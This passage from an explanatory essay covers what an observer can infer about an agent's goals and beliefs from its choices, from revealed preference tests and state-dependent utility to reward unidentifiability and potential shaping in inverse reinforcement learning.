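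Even if Tom's choices revealed his whole ranking, they would not determine the size of his utilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that any increasing transformation of a fitting utility function also fits. Squaring √a + √b changes none of Tom's purchases, but it could change his gambles, because choices under risk depend on how large the utilities are, as the mushroom picker's did. Purchases at known prices therefore don't tell an observer enough about an agent who faces risk.

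### How serious a failure is

Andrews describes Afriat's cost-efficiency index, a common measure of how far a record is from passing. To calculate it, we count a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the record passes, or the upper limit of those values if there is no largest. Clara's record fails whenever e is at least 6/9, so her index is 2/3. Economists often interpret this to mean that she wasted up to a third of her budget.

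Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the conflict. If the prices kept alternating, he could buy four apples and a pear for 6 on Monday and sell them to Clara for 9 on Tuesday. He could then buy one apple and four pears for 6 and sell them to her for 9 the next time pears were expensive. Andrews points out that this measure is positive whenever the axiom fails, while the cost-efficiency index can equal 1 even when it fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one the shopper bought.

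### Describing outcomes more finely

Clara may still have a goal. So far, we have counted one apple and four pears as the same outcome on both days. If we include the day of purchase in the outcome, no outcome is available on both days, and her choices can't conflict. She might value a bundle at a + 2b on Mondays and 2a + b on Tuesdays, and then each purchase was as good as any she could afford.

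An observer can make any record of choices fit a goal by including the date in every outcome and constructing a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever the agent did that day. But such a function implies nothing about what the agent will do tomorrow, and a function built the same way would have fitted equally well if the agent had done something else.

Some finer descriptions are reasonable, however. Clara may enjoy serving her guests expensive fruit, so that a pear at 2 is better to serve than the same pear at 1. She may instead take a high price as a sign of quality, in which case her beliefs explain the purchases, or she may have made a mistake. Her receipts would be the same in all three cases.

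### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen went further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), calling the idea that choices can be consistent in themselves "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

His best-known example is a guest at a dinner table who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but takes an apple when there are two. This breaks the weak axiom, because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. Her behaviour still makes sense, because taking an apple leaves the others without one only in the first case.

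Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but whether two choices conflict depends on the person's goal. A guest might leave the last apple one evening and take an apple on another. Leaving the last apple conflicts with her goal if she wanted only to eat as much fruit as possible, but not if she also wanted to be polite.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss two more of Sen's cases. Somebody accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the offer changes what the person believes about the host. A reader might choose the government's newspaper from several on sale but refuse to buy it when the government has banned all the others. In both cases, the meaning of a choice depends on the other options available.

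I think Sen is right that choices alone cannot be inconsistent. The test is still useful, because the observer can state the assumptions that come from outside the choices and then check the choices against them.

### Limits on description

Bossert and Suzumura show how to do this for norms. The observer lists the options a norm forbids in each situation, then compares each choice only with the options the norm permits. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, a guest who leaves it does not reveal that she prefers going without. When she takes one of two apples, she reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing, so the two choices no longer conflict. Bossert and Suzumura prove that, given the norm, some preference fits a whole set of choices exactly when the choices satisfy modified versions of the revealed preference axioms.

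They place almost no restrictions on what a norm may forbid. An observer who wrote the list of forbidden options after seeing the choices could include everything the agent did not choose, and every record of choices would pass the test. A record can fail only if the observer settles the norm on other grounds, such as what the guest says about manners or how people at that table usually behave.

The same applies to descriptions of outcomes. If the observer decides in advance that the day of the week does not matter, Clara's record fails again. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule would probably exclude the day of the week and allow politeness, but anyone applying it must already have a view about what it is rational to care about.

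Any limit of this kind is an assumption about the agent's goal. Treating a pear on Monday and a pear on Tuesday as the same outcome assumes that Clara is indifferent between them. Treating the last apple as just another apple assumes that the guest doesn't care about leaving the others without one. So the test checks only whether the choices fit some goal that ignores whatever the description leaves out, not whether they fit any goal at all.

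More choices can test such an assumption only in part. An observer could ask Clara on Sunday whether she would rather receive a pear on Monday or on Tuesday. If she does not mind, that is some evidence that the day makes no difference to her, but only if she wants the same things on Sunday as later in the week. The guest's case is even harder to test because no basket offers her both the last apple and an apple with another left beside it, so she can never choose between the two directly.

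Andrews makes a similar assumption when he proposes testing language models with the generalised axiom. He suggests giving the model one role, such as a particular kind of investor, and checking its choices only within that role, because it is unclear whether choices made in different roles should be consistent.

### An experiment with fifty budgets

A pass means little if somebody choosing at random would probably pass too. Suppose a shopper has 9 to spend on each of Clara's two days, and every split between apples and pears is equally likely. He fails only if he spends less than a third of the day's budget on apples on Monday and less than a third on pears on Tuesday, which has a probability of 1/9. The probability is the same with Tom's budget of 6, so a random shopper would pass eight times out of nine, and Tom's pass is very weak evidence that he has a goal.

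With more budgets, the test becomes much harder to pass by luck. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied it to 154 subjects from a laboratory experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014). Each subject made 50 choices, dividing a budget between three accounts at prices that changed each round. Only one account would pay out, and subjects knew the probability that it would be a particular one of the three, but not the probabilities for the other two. One randomly chosen round determined their earnings.

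Of the 154 subjects, 20 (13%) satisfied the generalised axiom perfectly. Most of the others came fairly close, and at least 68% had a cost-efficiency index above 0.9. No subject passed a stricter test of whether they maximised expected utility while treating the three accounts as equally likely to pay out.

Dembo and colleagues call the experiment a powerful test, and a rough calculation supports this. The experiment's 50 budgets form 1,225 pairs. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives a three-good example with two budgets in which random choices conflict about 5% of the time. If that rate held for the average pair in the experiment, a subject choosing at random would have about 61 conflicting pairs on average, and a perfect record would be extremely unlikely. This estimate is only illustrative because the experiment used different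 budgets, but luck is not a plausible explanation for 20 perfect records.

The 134 failures are harder to interpret. *GARP-EFM* (2026), which uses the same data and reports the same 20 passes, concludes that utility maximisation cannot explain all the choices of a subject who fails. This is true if the subject cares only about the tokens in each account. But a subject who likes to vary her choices from round to round could fail while pursuing that goal perfectly well.

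Outside the laboratory, the test can be easy to pass. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share of random choices that satisfy the generalised axiom approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A conflict arises only if the shopper concentrates her spending on particular goods, as Clara does, so that each bundle would have been cheap at the other day's prices. Random spending over many goods is usually spread too evenly for that. In simulations based on the spread of prices in American grocery data, a random shopper with ten purchases and nine goods passes more than 90% of the time. More purchases make the test harder to pass, but even with 50, the pass rate reaches 95% when there are 20 goods.

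Observers can make the test stricter by assuming more about the goal. They commonly assume that goods fall into groups, such as fruit and clothing, and that a shopper's ranking of fruit selections does not depend on which clothes she buys. With 24 goods and ten purchases, Crawford and Tian find that random choices pass the ordinary test 99.96% of the time. If the goods are assumed to form six groups of four, at most 7% pass, and 0.5% pass if total utility must also be the sum of the groups' utilities. But a shopper who fails the stricter test may still have a goal, one in which the fruit she prefers depends on the clothes she buys.

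## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

Clara and Tom know what they are buying. When agents don't know what they will get, their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their goals, and many agents have to choose this way. Ruth, who sells ice cream, is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. She may give rain a probability of 1/2 and value a dollar equally either way. Or she may give rain a probability of 1/4 and value a dollar three times as much when it rains, because she earns nothing on wet days. The tickets would still be worth the same to her, since 1/4 · 3 = 3/4 · 1.

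On the second interpretation, Ruth's utility is state-dependent, meaning the same prize is worth different amounts to her in different states of the world. This is fairly common. For example, money may be worth less to someone who is too ill to enjoy it.

### Why more bets do not help

Credences and utilities enter the expected utility formula only as products. If an observer halves the probability of a state and doubles the utility of everything that can happen in it, the products stay the same. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. Let p(s) be the probability of state s on the first interpretation, and u(x) the utility of prize x. Take any other probabilities q(s), provided that neither set gives any state a probability of zero, and let the utility of prize x in state s be

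uₛ(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x)

Multiplying this by q(s) gives p(s) · u(x), so every act has the same expected utility as before. In Ruth's case, the probability of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the utility of a dollar in rain rises from 1 to 2. The probability of dry weather rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the utility of a dollar in dry weather falls from 1 to 2/3.

| Bet | Rain 1/2, a dollar always worth 1 | Rain 1/4, a dollar worth 2 in rain and 2/3 if dry |
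|---|---|---|
| $10 if it rains | 5 | 1/4 · 20 = 5 |
| $8 if it stays dry | 4 | 3/4 · 16/3 = 4 |
| $4 either way | 4 | 1/4 · 8 + 3/4 · 8/3 = 4 |

The two columns would match for any other bet on the weather. The observer could also choose q to describe Ruth as thinking rain almost certain, or almost impossible. This is a more serious problem than the arbitrary unit of utility, because multiplying Ruth's utilities by different numbers in different states changes what the observer says she believes.

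Comparing a bet on rain with a bet on a coin toss does not settle the matter either. Suppose Ruth is also indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. She may give rain a probability of 1/2 and value a dollar equally whether or not it rains. Or she may give rain a probability of 1/4 and value a dollar at 3 in rain and 1 otherwise. In that case the ticket on heads has an expected utility of 1/2 · (1/4 · 3 + 3/4 · 1) = 3/4, and the ticket on rain has the same expected utility, 1/4 · 3 = 3/4.

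The observer learns more by watching Ruth respond to new evidence. Suppose her barometer falls and she now values a dollar in rain as much as six dollars in dry weather. If the worth of money to her has not changed, her odds of rain have risen sixfold, but the observer cannot tell whether they rose from 1:1 to 6:1 or from 1:3 to 2:1. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) make a similar point about Bayes' rule in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*: two interpretations that start with different probabilities end with different ones, yet still predict the same choices.

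Bets on the weather do not even show whether someone wants rain. If the observer adds 100 to the utility of every outcome in which it rains, the expected utility of every bet rises by 100 times the probability of rain, so the ranking of the bets stays the same. The gardener and his neighbour, who want opposite weather, could therefore place identical bets.

Financial prices have the same ambiguity. If a security that pays a dollar only in a market crash costs 6 cents, investors may think a crash is about 6% likely. Or they may think it is about 3% likely but value a dollar about twice as much in a crash, when they have lost money elsewhere.

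### How Savage obtained a unique probability

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) proves that an agent's choices determine her probabilities. Savage begins with preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of prizes to states of the world. If an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on frost, Savage takes this to mean that she thinks rain is more likely.

Two of his axioms make this reading possible. One requires that if she prefers one prize to another outright, she also prefers it given any event that she considers possible. The other requires that her choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on frost to win $100, she must make the same choice to win $25. His other axioms ensure, among other things, that she can divide the possible states into very fine parts. Together, the axioms imply that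 exactly one probability function and one utility function represent her preferences, apart from the choice of zero and unit for utility.

The word "exactly" here depends on the assumption that each prize has the same utility in every state, which, as Baccelli stresses, the axioms do not imply. Ruth's preferences are the same on both interpretations, so they satisfy the axioms on both. Savage's theorem picks out the probability of 1/2 only because the interpretation with 1/4 uses a state-dependent utility.

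The axioms rule out some forms of state dependence. Karni and Schmeidler describe a buyer of life insurance who does not mind financial risk while he is alive but dislikes it for the money he leaves behind. His utility is the amount of money if he is alive and its square root if he is dead. He can stake a prize on an event with probability 1/20 in which he is alive, or on an event with probability 1/3 in which he is dead.

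| Prize | Staked on the event in which he lives | Staked on the event in which he dies |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100/20 = 5 | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 |
| $25 | 25/20 = 1.25 | 5/3 ≈ 1.7 |

A man who bets on living when the prize is larger and on dying when it is smaller violates Savage's second axiom, and an observer could detect this. But if dying divided the utility of every sum by five, he would bet on the same event whatever the prize. His bets would then look like those of a man with different beliefs, for whom money has the same utility whether he lives or dies.

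Frank Ramsey tried to avoid the problem in the 1920s by starting from an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral. If she also doesn't care which of two prizes she gets if the event happens and which she gets if it doesn't, its probability should be 1/2. Davidson later used a version of this method that mentions only her choices between bets. Baccelli objects that this version does not show that each prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. The observer has to assume this, though it is plausible for a coin toss.

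### The same money in two currencies

*State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, shows that the "unique" probability inferred from an agent's choices depends on which outcomes the observer treats as constant in value. This can make even a natural-seeming default ambiguous, such as assuming that a dollar is always worth the same unless there is reason to think otherwise.

Suppose a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if a law passes and one that pays $100 if it fails. She knows that a dollar will buy one euro if the law passes and half a euro if it fails. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases concludes that she gives the law a probability of 1/2 of passing. But in euros, the first bet pays €100 and the second pays €50. If her utility is proportional to euros, then her indifference means that 100p = 50(1 − p), where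 p is the probability she gives to the law passing, so p is 1/3.

Both observers assume that the utility of money doesn't depend on the state, and both describe the same bets correctly. If the trader said she cares about what the money will buy, an observer could look up prices. But her answer would be evidence about her goals that doesn't come from her bets.

### Aumann's objection and Savage's reply

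The best-known criticism of Savage's assumption is in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Aumann, a game theorist, imagined a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to survive as a fair coin is to land heads, but he would rather bet on her survival than on the coin, because money would mean little to him without her. Using Savage's method, we would conclude that he thinks her survival more likely than heads. If money were worth a fifth as much to him after her death, we would infer from his bets that he gives her a 5/6 chance of living, when he actually gives her a 1/2 chance.

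Savage replied within weeks. He admitted that the difficulty was serious but proposed to treat the man's whole situation, including his wife's health, as part of the prize. A given prize would then have the same value in every state. The man must then be able to consider an act that gives him a healthy wife in the state where she dies on the operating table. Savage was willing to accept this, and regarded his theory as a framework that real decisions might fit only with some forcing.

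Aumann had anticipated such acts. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes his example: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Nobody can offer the man such a bet, so none of his choices will show how he ranks it. With Savage's reply, the theorem still holds, but the probabilities no longer come entirely from observable choices.

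Schipper shows that the problem extends beyond the examples of wives and weather. Someone can own a firm or not, and either action may lead to $100 or nothing. If a state specifies what each action would lead to, there are four states: both actions pay, only owning pays, only not owning pays, or neither pays. Savage's theory requires preferences over all 16 ways of assigning $100 or nothing to these states. But whatever the person does, she gets $100 in the state where both actions pay and nothing in the state where neither does, so only four of the 16 assignments are coherent. These exclude "$100 whatever happens", a constant prize of the kind Savage's theorem relies on. An observer who considers only the four coherent assignments cannot learn from the person's choices how likely she thinks it is that both actions pay, or that neither does.

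The observer also has to assume that the agent has the same possible states of the world in mind as the observer does. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If the person wants only to win, no probabilities for the three colours fit both choices. Schipper points out that a slightly suspicious person could make both choices without violating expected utility. She might think that there are 30 balls of each colour and one further ball that the experimenter has not mentioned, which would pay out on red in the first pair of bets and on "green or blue" in the second. If a winning bet pays $100, betting on red is then worth about $34 to her and green about $33, while "green or blue" is worth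 about $67 and "red or blue" about $66.

### Jeffrey's theory of desirability

Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that does not need impossible bets, such as one whose prize is sunshine if it rains. In it, an agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains", by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Prizes and states are both propositions, so the theory does not have to combine every prize with every state.

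The ranking still does not determine the probabilities. Suppose the gardener gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another interpretation gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. To add a third proposition to the comparison, suppose morning rain is half as probable as rain, and he likes rain equally at any time of day.

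| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| It rains or stays dry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It rains in the morning or stays dry | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| It stays dry | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Both interpretations rank the four propositions in the same order. Under the second, the gardener is more confident of rain and more upset by the thought of a dry day.

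This works for every proposition. Let P be a proposition's probability and D its desirability on the first interpretation. Its probability on the second is P plus half of P · D, or P(1 + D/2). Probability times desirability is the same on both interpretations (for example, 1/2 for rain and −1/2 for dry weather), so the second desirability is D / (1 + D/2). This rises whenever D rises, as long as 1 + D/2 is positive.

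The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out all the changes of this kind that leave the ranking alone:

P′ = P(cD + d) and D′ = (aD + b) / (cD + d)

Here ad − bc must be positive, and cD + d must be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true. The gardener's example has a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2. If c is zero, only the zero and unit of desirability change. Otherwise the probabilities change too. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero, because any other value would make cD + d negative for some proposition. The probabilities are then unique, but no finite record of choices could show that an agent's desirabilities are unlimited.

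The gardener's ranking leaves less freedom than Ruth's bets. If the agent finds two propositions equally desirable, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so the ranking determines which is more probable. It also shows that the gardener wants rain, which bets could not show. But he cannot choose the weather, so an observer would usually have to ask him how he ranks such news.

### Choosing a probability by convention

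Economists often need a single probability even when they cannot show that the agent believes it. Karni and Schmeidler weaken Savage's second axiom so that it applies only within groups of states. For the buyer of life insurance, the states in which he lives form one group and the states in which he dies form another. We can then infer from his choices how likely he thinks each state is relative to others in its group, but not how likely he thinks each group is.

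To fill this gap, they rescale the utilities so that a small gain from the agent's present wealth adds the same utility in every state. Some useful results about investment still hold under the resulting probabilities, including Kenneth Arrow's result that an investor who dislikes risk will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than a safe asset's.

Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 1/4, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her in rain, and an asset gains $1.20 if it rains and loses $1 if it stays dry. By her own beliefs, she expects to lose 45 cents on the asset. But buying a small amount raises her expected utility, because 1/4 · 3 · 1.20 is greater than 3/4 · 1. The rescaled probability of rain is 1/2, which gives an expected gain of 10 cents and correctly predicts that she will buy.

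Karni and Schmeidler do not claim that such a probability represents the agent's belief. It can also change when her wealth changes, even if her opinion about the weather does not. It is therefore suitable for predicting small investments but not for judging whether Ruth is a good forecaster.

### Agents who can influence events

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a different solution in 1961, for agents who can affect what happens. Suppose a student can bet on passing or failing an exam. Her probability of passing is 0.8 if she bets on passing, because she then studies, and 0.5 if she bets on failing, because she doesn't. An observer who wants to rescale these probabilities must find multipliers that work for both bets.

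Let x be the multiplier for the probability of passing and y the multiplier for the probability of failing. In each case the new probabilities must add up to 1:

0.8x + 0.2y = 1
0.5x + 0.5y = 1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3(x − y) = 0, so x = y = 1 and no other interpretation is possible. Ruth cannot influence the weather, so she has only one equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. It has many solutions, including the multipliers of 1/2 and 3/2 that turn her probabilities into 1/4 and 3/4.

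Baccelli proves more generally that, with n states, the agent's probabilities are unique if her different acts lead to n linearly independent sets of probabilities, meaning that no set is a weighted sum of the others. His example of a failure has three states and these three sets: (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The third is twice the second minus the first, so it adds no new equation. An observer can replace the three sets with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) by applying the same three multipliers to each.

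The result needs strong assumptions. Influencing events must be no burden to the agent, or an equal burden whatever she does, and this is hardly true of studying. The value of a prize can depend on the state but not on the act that led to it. If a student enjoys her winnings more when she has worked for them, the observer can rescale the utilities separately for each bet, and the proof fails.

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini concluded that an observer can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only if the agent can influence the events. Baccelli disputes this, because the proof requires only that the agent's probabilities differ from act to act, and they also differ for some agents who have no influence. Suppose a cautious man is unsure whether the probability of rain is 0.3 or 0.6, and judges every bet by the less favourable figure. He uses 0.3 for a bet on rain and 0.6 for a bet on dry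 weather. These give two independent equations, so his probabilities are unique under the same assumptions.

Oddly, the method works for some agents who depart from expected utility but never for those who follow it. The figures of 0.3 and 0.6 are unique, but they may still mix belief with preference. Baccelli acknowledges that they may reflect the man's dislike of uncertainty as much as his opinion about the weather.

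### Beliefs inferred from a known goal

If the observer knows what a dollar is worth to Ruth in each kind of weather, her bets reveal her probabilities. Sport offers real cases, because we can reasonably assume that players want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of professional tennis. The server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and with some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, the choice of serves reveals how likely the server thinks each serve is to succeed.

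*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses records of professional matches that show whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. In equilibrium, a server who mixes these directions must have the same chance of winning the game with each, or he would do better to use one more often. Anderson and colleagues reject this equality for most of the elite players they studied. They calculate that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing his serves optimally, as long as Djokovic did not adapt.

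To find out why players miss such gains, the researchers estimated what servers would have to believe for their choices to make sense. They tested three possible goals, which were winning the whole game, winning the current point and winning with the current serve. The last usually doesn't fit players' behaviour, because they serve differently on first and second serves, as they should if they care about having a second chance. In most cases, the best fit is a server who tries to win each point but has mistaken beliefs about his own and his opponent's strengths. Given those beliefs, his serves are close to optimal.

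The goal in this study is less fixed than it sounds, because Anderson and colleagues chose between goals partly by asking which would make the players' beliefs more accurate. They nearly always reject the goal of winning the whole game because it would imply that servers are far too pessimistic. A server might also avoid a direction because it strains his shoulder. Researchers who model him as caring only about winning would then infer that he has a false belief. The apparent mistakes are also in dispute. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders (2023) studied nearly 500,000 serves and found win rates close to equilibrium, though they did not model the effects of earlier serves and the score in the same way as Anderson and colleagues.

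Economists more often fix the beliefs and infer the goal. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies, which the observer can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If it is wrong, the agent's mistaken beliefs distort the estimate of its goal. For example, a tennis player who underrates his body serve would appear to dislike serving at the body.

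### Generosity and fear of refusal

In other settings the observer knows neither what the agent believes nor what it wants. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer close to half, and many people have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. The econometrician Charles Manski pointed out in the early 2000s that a selfish proposer would make the same offer if he feared that a low one would be refused.

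Suppose a proposer dividing $10 offers $5 rather than $2, and is sure the other player will accept $5. If he cares only about money, he must think an offer of $2 has less than a 5/8 chance of being accepted, because 8 · 5/8 = 5. If he is certain it would be accepted, he must dislike inequality. For example, he might value a split at his own payment minus some fraction k of the difference between the two payments. Keeping $8 is then worth 8 − 6k to him, which is less than 5 if k is more than 1/2. Many combinations of a weaker fear of rejection and a weaker dislike of inequality would also explain the offer.

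Manski's remedy was to ask proposers how likely they think each offer is to be accepted. Another is to change the game so that this belief no longer matters. In the dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. People give less on average than in the ultimatum game but usually more than nothing, which suggests that both fairness and fear of rejection motivate ultimatum offers. This comparison assumes that proposers care about fairness equally in both games.

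### Prejudice and mistaken beliefs

The same question arises about discrimination. An employer who rejects applicants from some group may dislike the group or may believe, perhaps falsely, that its members are less productive, and we cannot tell which from the rejections alone.

Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy used the dictator game to separate beliefs from wants in a 2001 study of Israeli students. In their trust game, the first player had 20 shekels and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The first player knew the partner's name, which was typical either of Jews of European (Ashkenazic) origin or of Jews of Asian or African (Eastern) origin. First players sent about 15 shekels on average to partners with Ashkenazic names and about 8 to those with Eastern names.

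A dislike of Eastern Jews would explain the difference, but so would a belief that they return less money. In a second version, Fershtman and Gneezy again tripled the money but the partner could return nothing, so beliefs about the partner's honesty no longer mattered. The gap between the two groups largely disappeared. This suggests that the students had acted on a belief, but the experimenters found no sign that Eastern partners actually returned a smaller share.

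The design relies on the assumption that the students had the same goals in both versions. A student who resented Eastern Jews only when money was at risk would also have treated the groups equally in the second version. Still, the result is relevant to reducing the discrimination, because evidence about repayment could correct a mistaken belief but would not remove a dislike.

### Attribution before assessment

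Fershtman and Gneezy could call the students' belief mistaken only after they had established that it was a belief. Similarly, we have to know what Ruth believes before we can check it against the weather. Suppose it rains on half of the days when she is indifferent between the two tickets. She is well calibrated if she gives rain a probability of 1/2 on those days, but badly wrong if she gives it 1/4. The weather records are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which probability is hers.

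An observer might choose 1/2 because it makes the agent's beliefs accurate. Assuming accuracy is often sensible, particularly if the agent watches the sky for a living. But an observer who makes this assumption can't then cite the agent's accuracy as a discovery.

Asking Ruth for her probability would be simpler, and some decision theorists accept such reports as evidence. But paying her for accuracy can distort her report if money is worth more to her in some outcomes than in others. Suppose she believes that rain has a probability of 1/4, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if it rains. A money penalty based on the Brier score would then lead her to announce 1/2. If it actually rains half the time, an observer who took her announcement at face value would find her well calibrated, although her real belief was wrong.

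## Recovering a goal from a sequence of actions

Suppose an observer knows what an agent believes, the beliefs are correct, and the agent plans well. The agent's goal can still be hard to infer, because people do some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. A woman who climbs a hill every morning may enjoy the climb, or she may dislike it and want the view from the top.

An observer who only wants to predict tomorrow's walk can ignore the difference, but it matters if someone builds a cable car. Economists often have to predict the effects of such changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little, so past sales alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car buyers want and used this to calculate how they would respond to different taxes.

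### The inverse problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor, for which γ is the usual symbol in this field. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. If V(s) is the value of being in state s, meaning the expected discounted sum of rewards from then on, the value of taking action a there is

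Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E[V(s′)] is its average value, weighted by the probability of reaching each possible state after action a. An agent that plans well takes the action with the highest Q. Calculating the policy from the reward function is the forward problem, and inferring the reward function from the policy is the inverse problem.

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem in 1964, asking whether the best way of controlling a system reveals what the controller is minimising. In econometrics, the standard example became John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide whether to replace an engine or keep running it at a rising cost. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 what researchers can identify from such data. Computer scientists took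 up the problem, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, after a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills and scenery.

### What varying choices reveal

An agent that always takes the best action reveals very little about its rewards. The observer learns which action is best in each state, but not by how much. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward would make every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

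Real choices vary, and the standard models use this variation to measure how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Econometricians assume that each action carries a small random bonus that the agent sees and the observer does not. Computer scientists often assume instead that the agent gets some reward for keeping its choices varied. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent if the bonuses follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution. In both, the probability of taking action a in state s is

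π(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / [exp Q(s, a₁) + exp Q(s, a₂) + …]

where the sum covers all the actions available in s. An agent that takes a 73% of the time and b 27% of the time therefore values a at 1 more than b, because log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. As with utilities, the unit is arbitrary. The model treats all variation as part of good planning, which would be wrong for an agent whose choices vary because it makes mistakes.

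### Counting the unknowns

In this model, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the formula, so log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate the policy and the transition probabilities by watching for long enough, but never sees V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward function, which produces the observed policy.

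Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward function has |S||A| numbers. A policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The difference is |S|, one unknown for each state. With 100 states and five actions, the observer has to work out 500 numbers from 400.

More observations of the same kind do not close this gap, but they sharpen the estimate of whatever the behaviour can reveal. For reward functions that are weighted sums of given features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed sequences. But they measure error according to how strongly behaviour depends on each combination of weights, so errors that don't affect behaviour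 do not count.

One option is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits perfectly but only restates what the agent does, like a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever Clara bought that day. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make the similar assumption that the agent is myopic.

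### Potential shaping

Suppose that reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. If we write out the formula for each and subtract, the term log π(a|s) cancels. Writing h for V₁ − V₂, we get

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

So any two reward functions that fit the same policy differ by a term of this form. The converse also holds, and adding such a term for any bounded function h leaves behaviour unchanged. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

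[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

Everything cancels except −h(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the addition changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Ng and two colleagues described this operation in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 5 to every reward.

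Shaping moves reward between an action and its consequences. Nora and Omar both start at a junction, S. A steep path, a, leads to a hilltop, X, and a level path, b, leads to a village, Y. Each of them stays at whichever place they reach. Both have a discount factor of 0.9. Nora likes climbing and cares about nothing else, while Omar hates climbing but loves the view from the hilltop.

| | Nora | Omar |
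|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the steep path | 1 | −8 |
| Reward for taking the level path | 0 | 0 |
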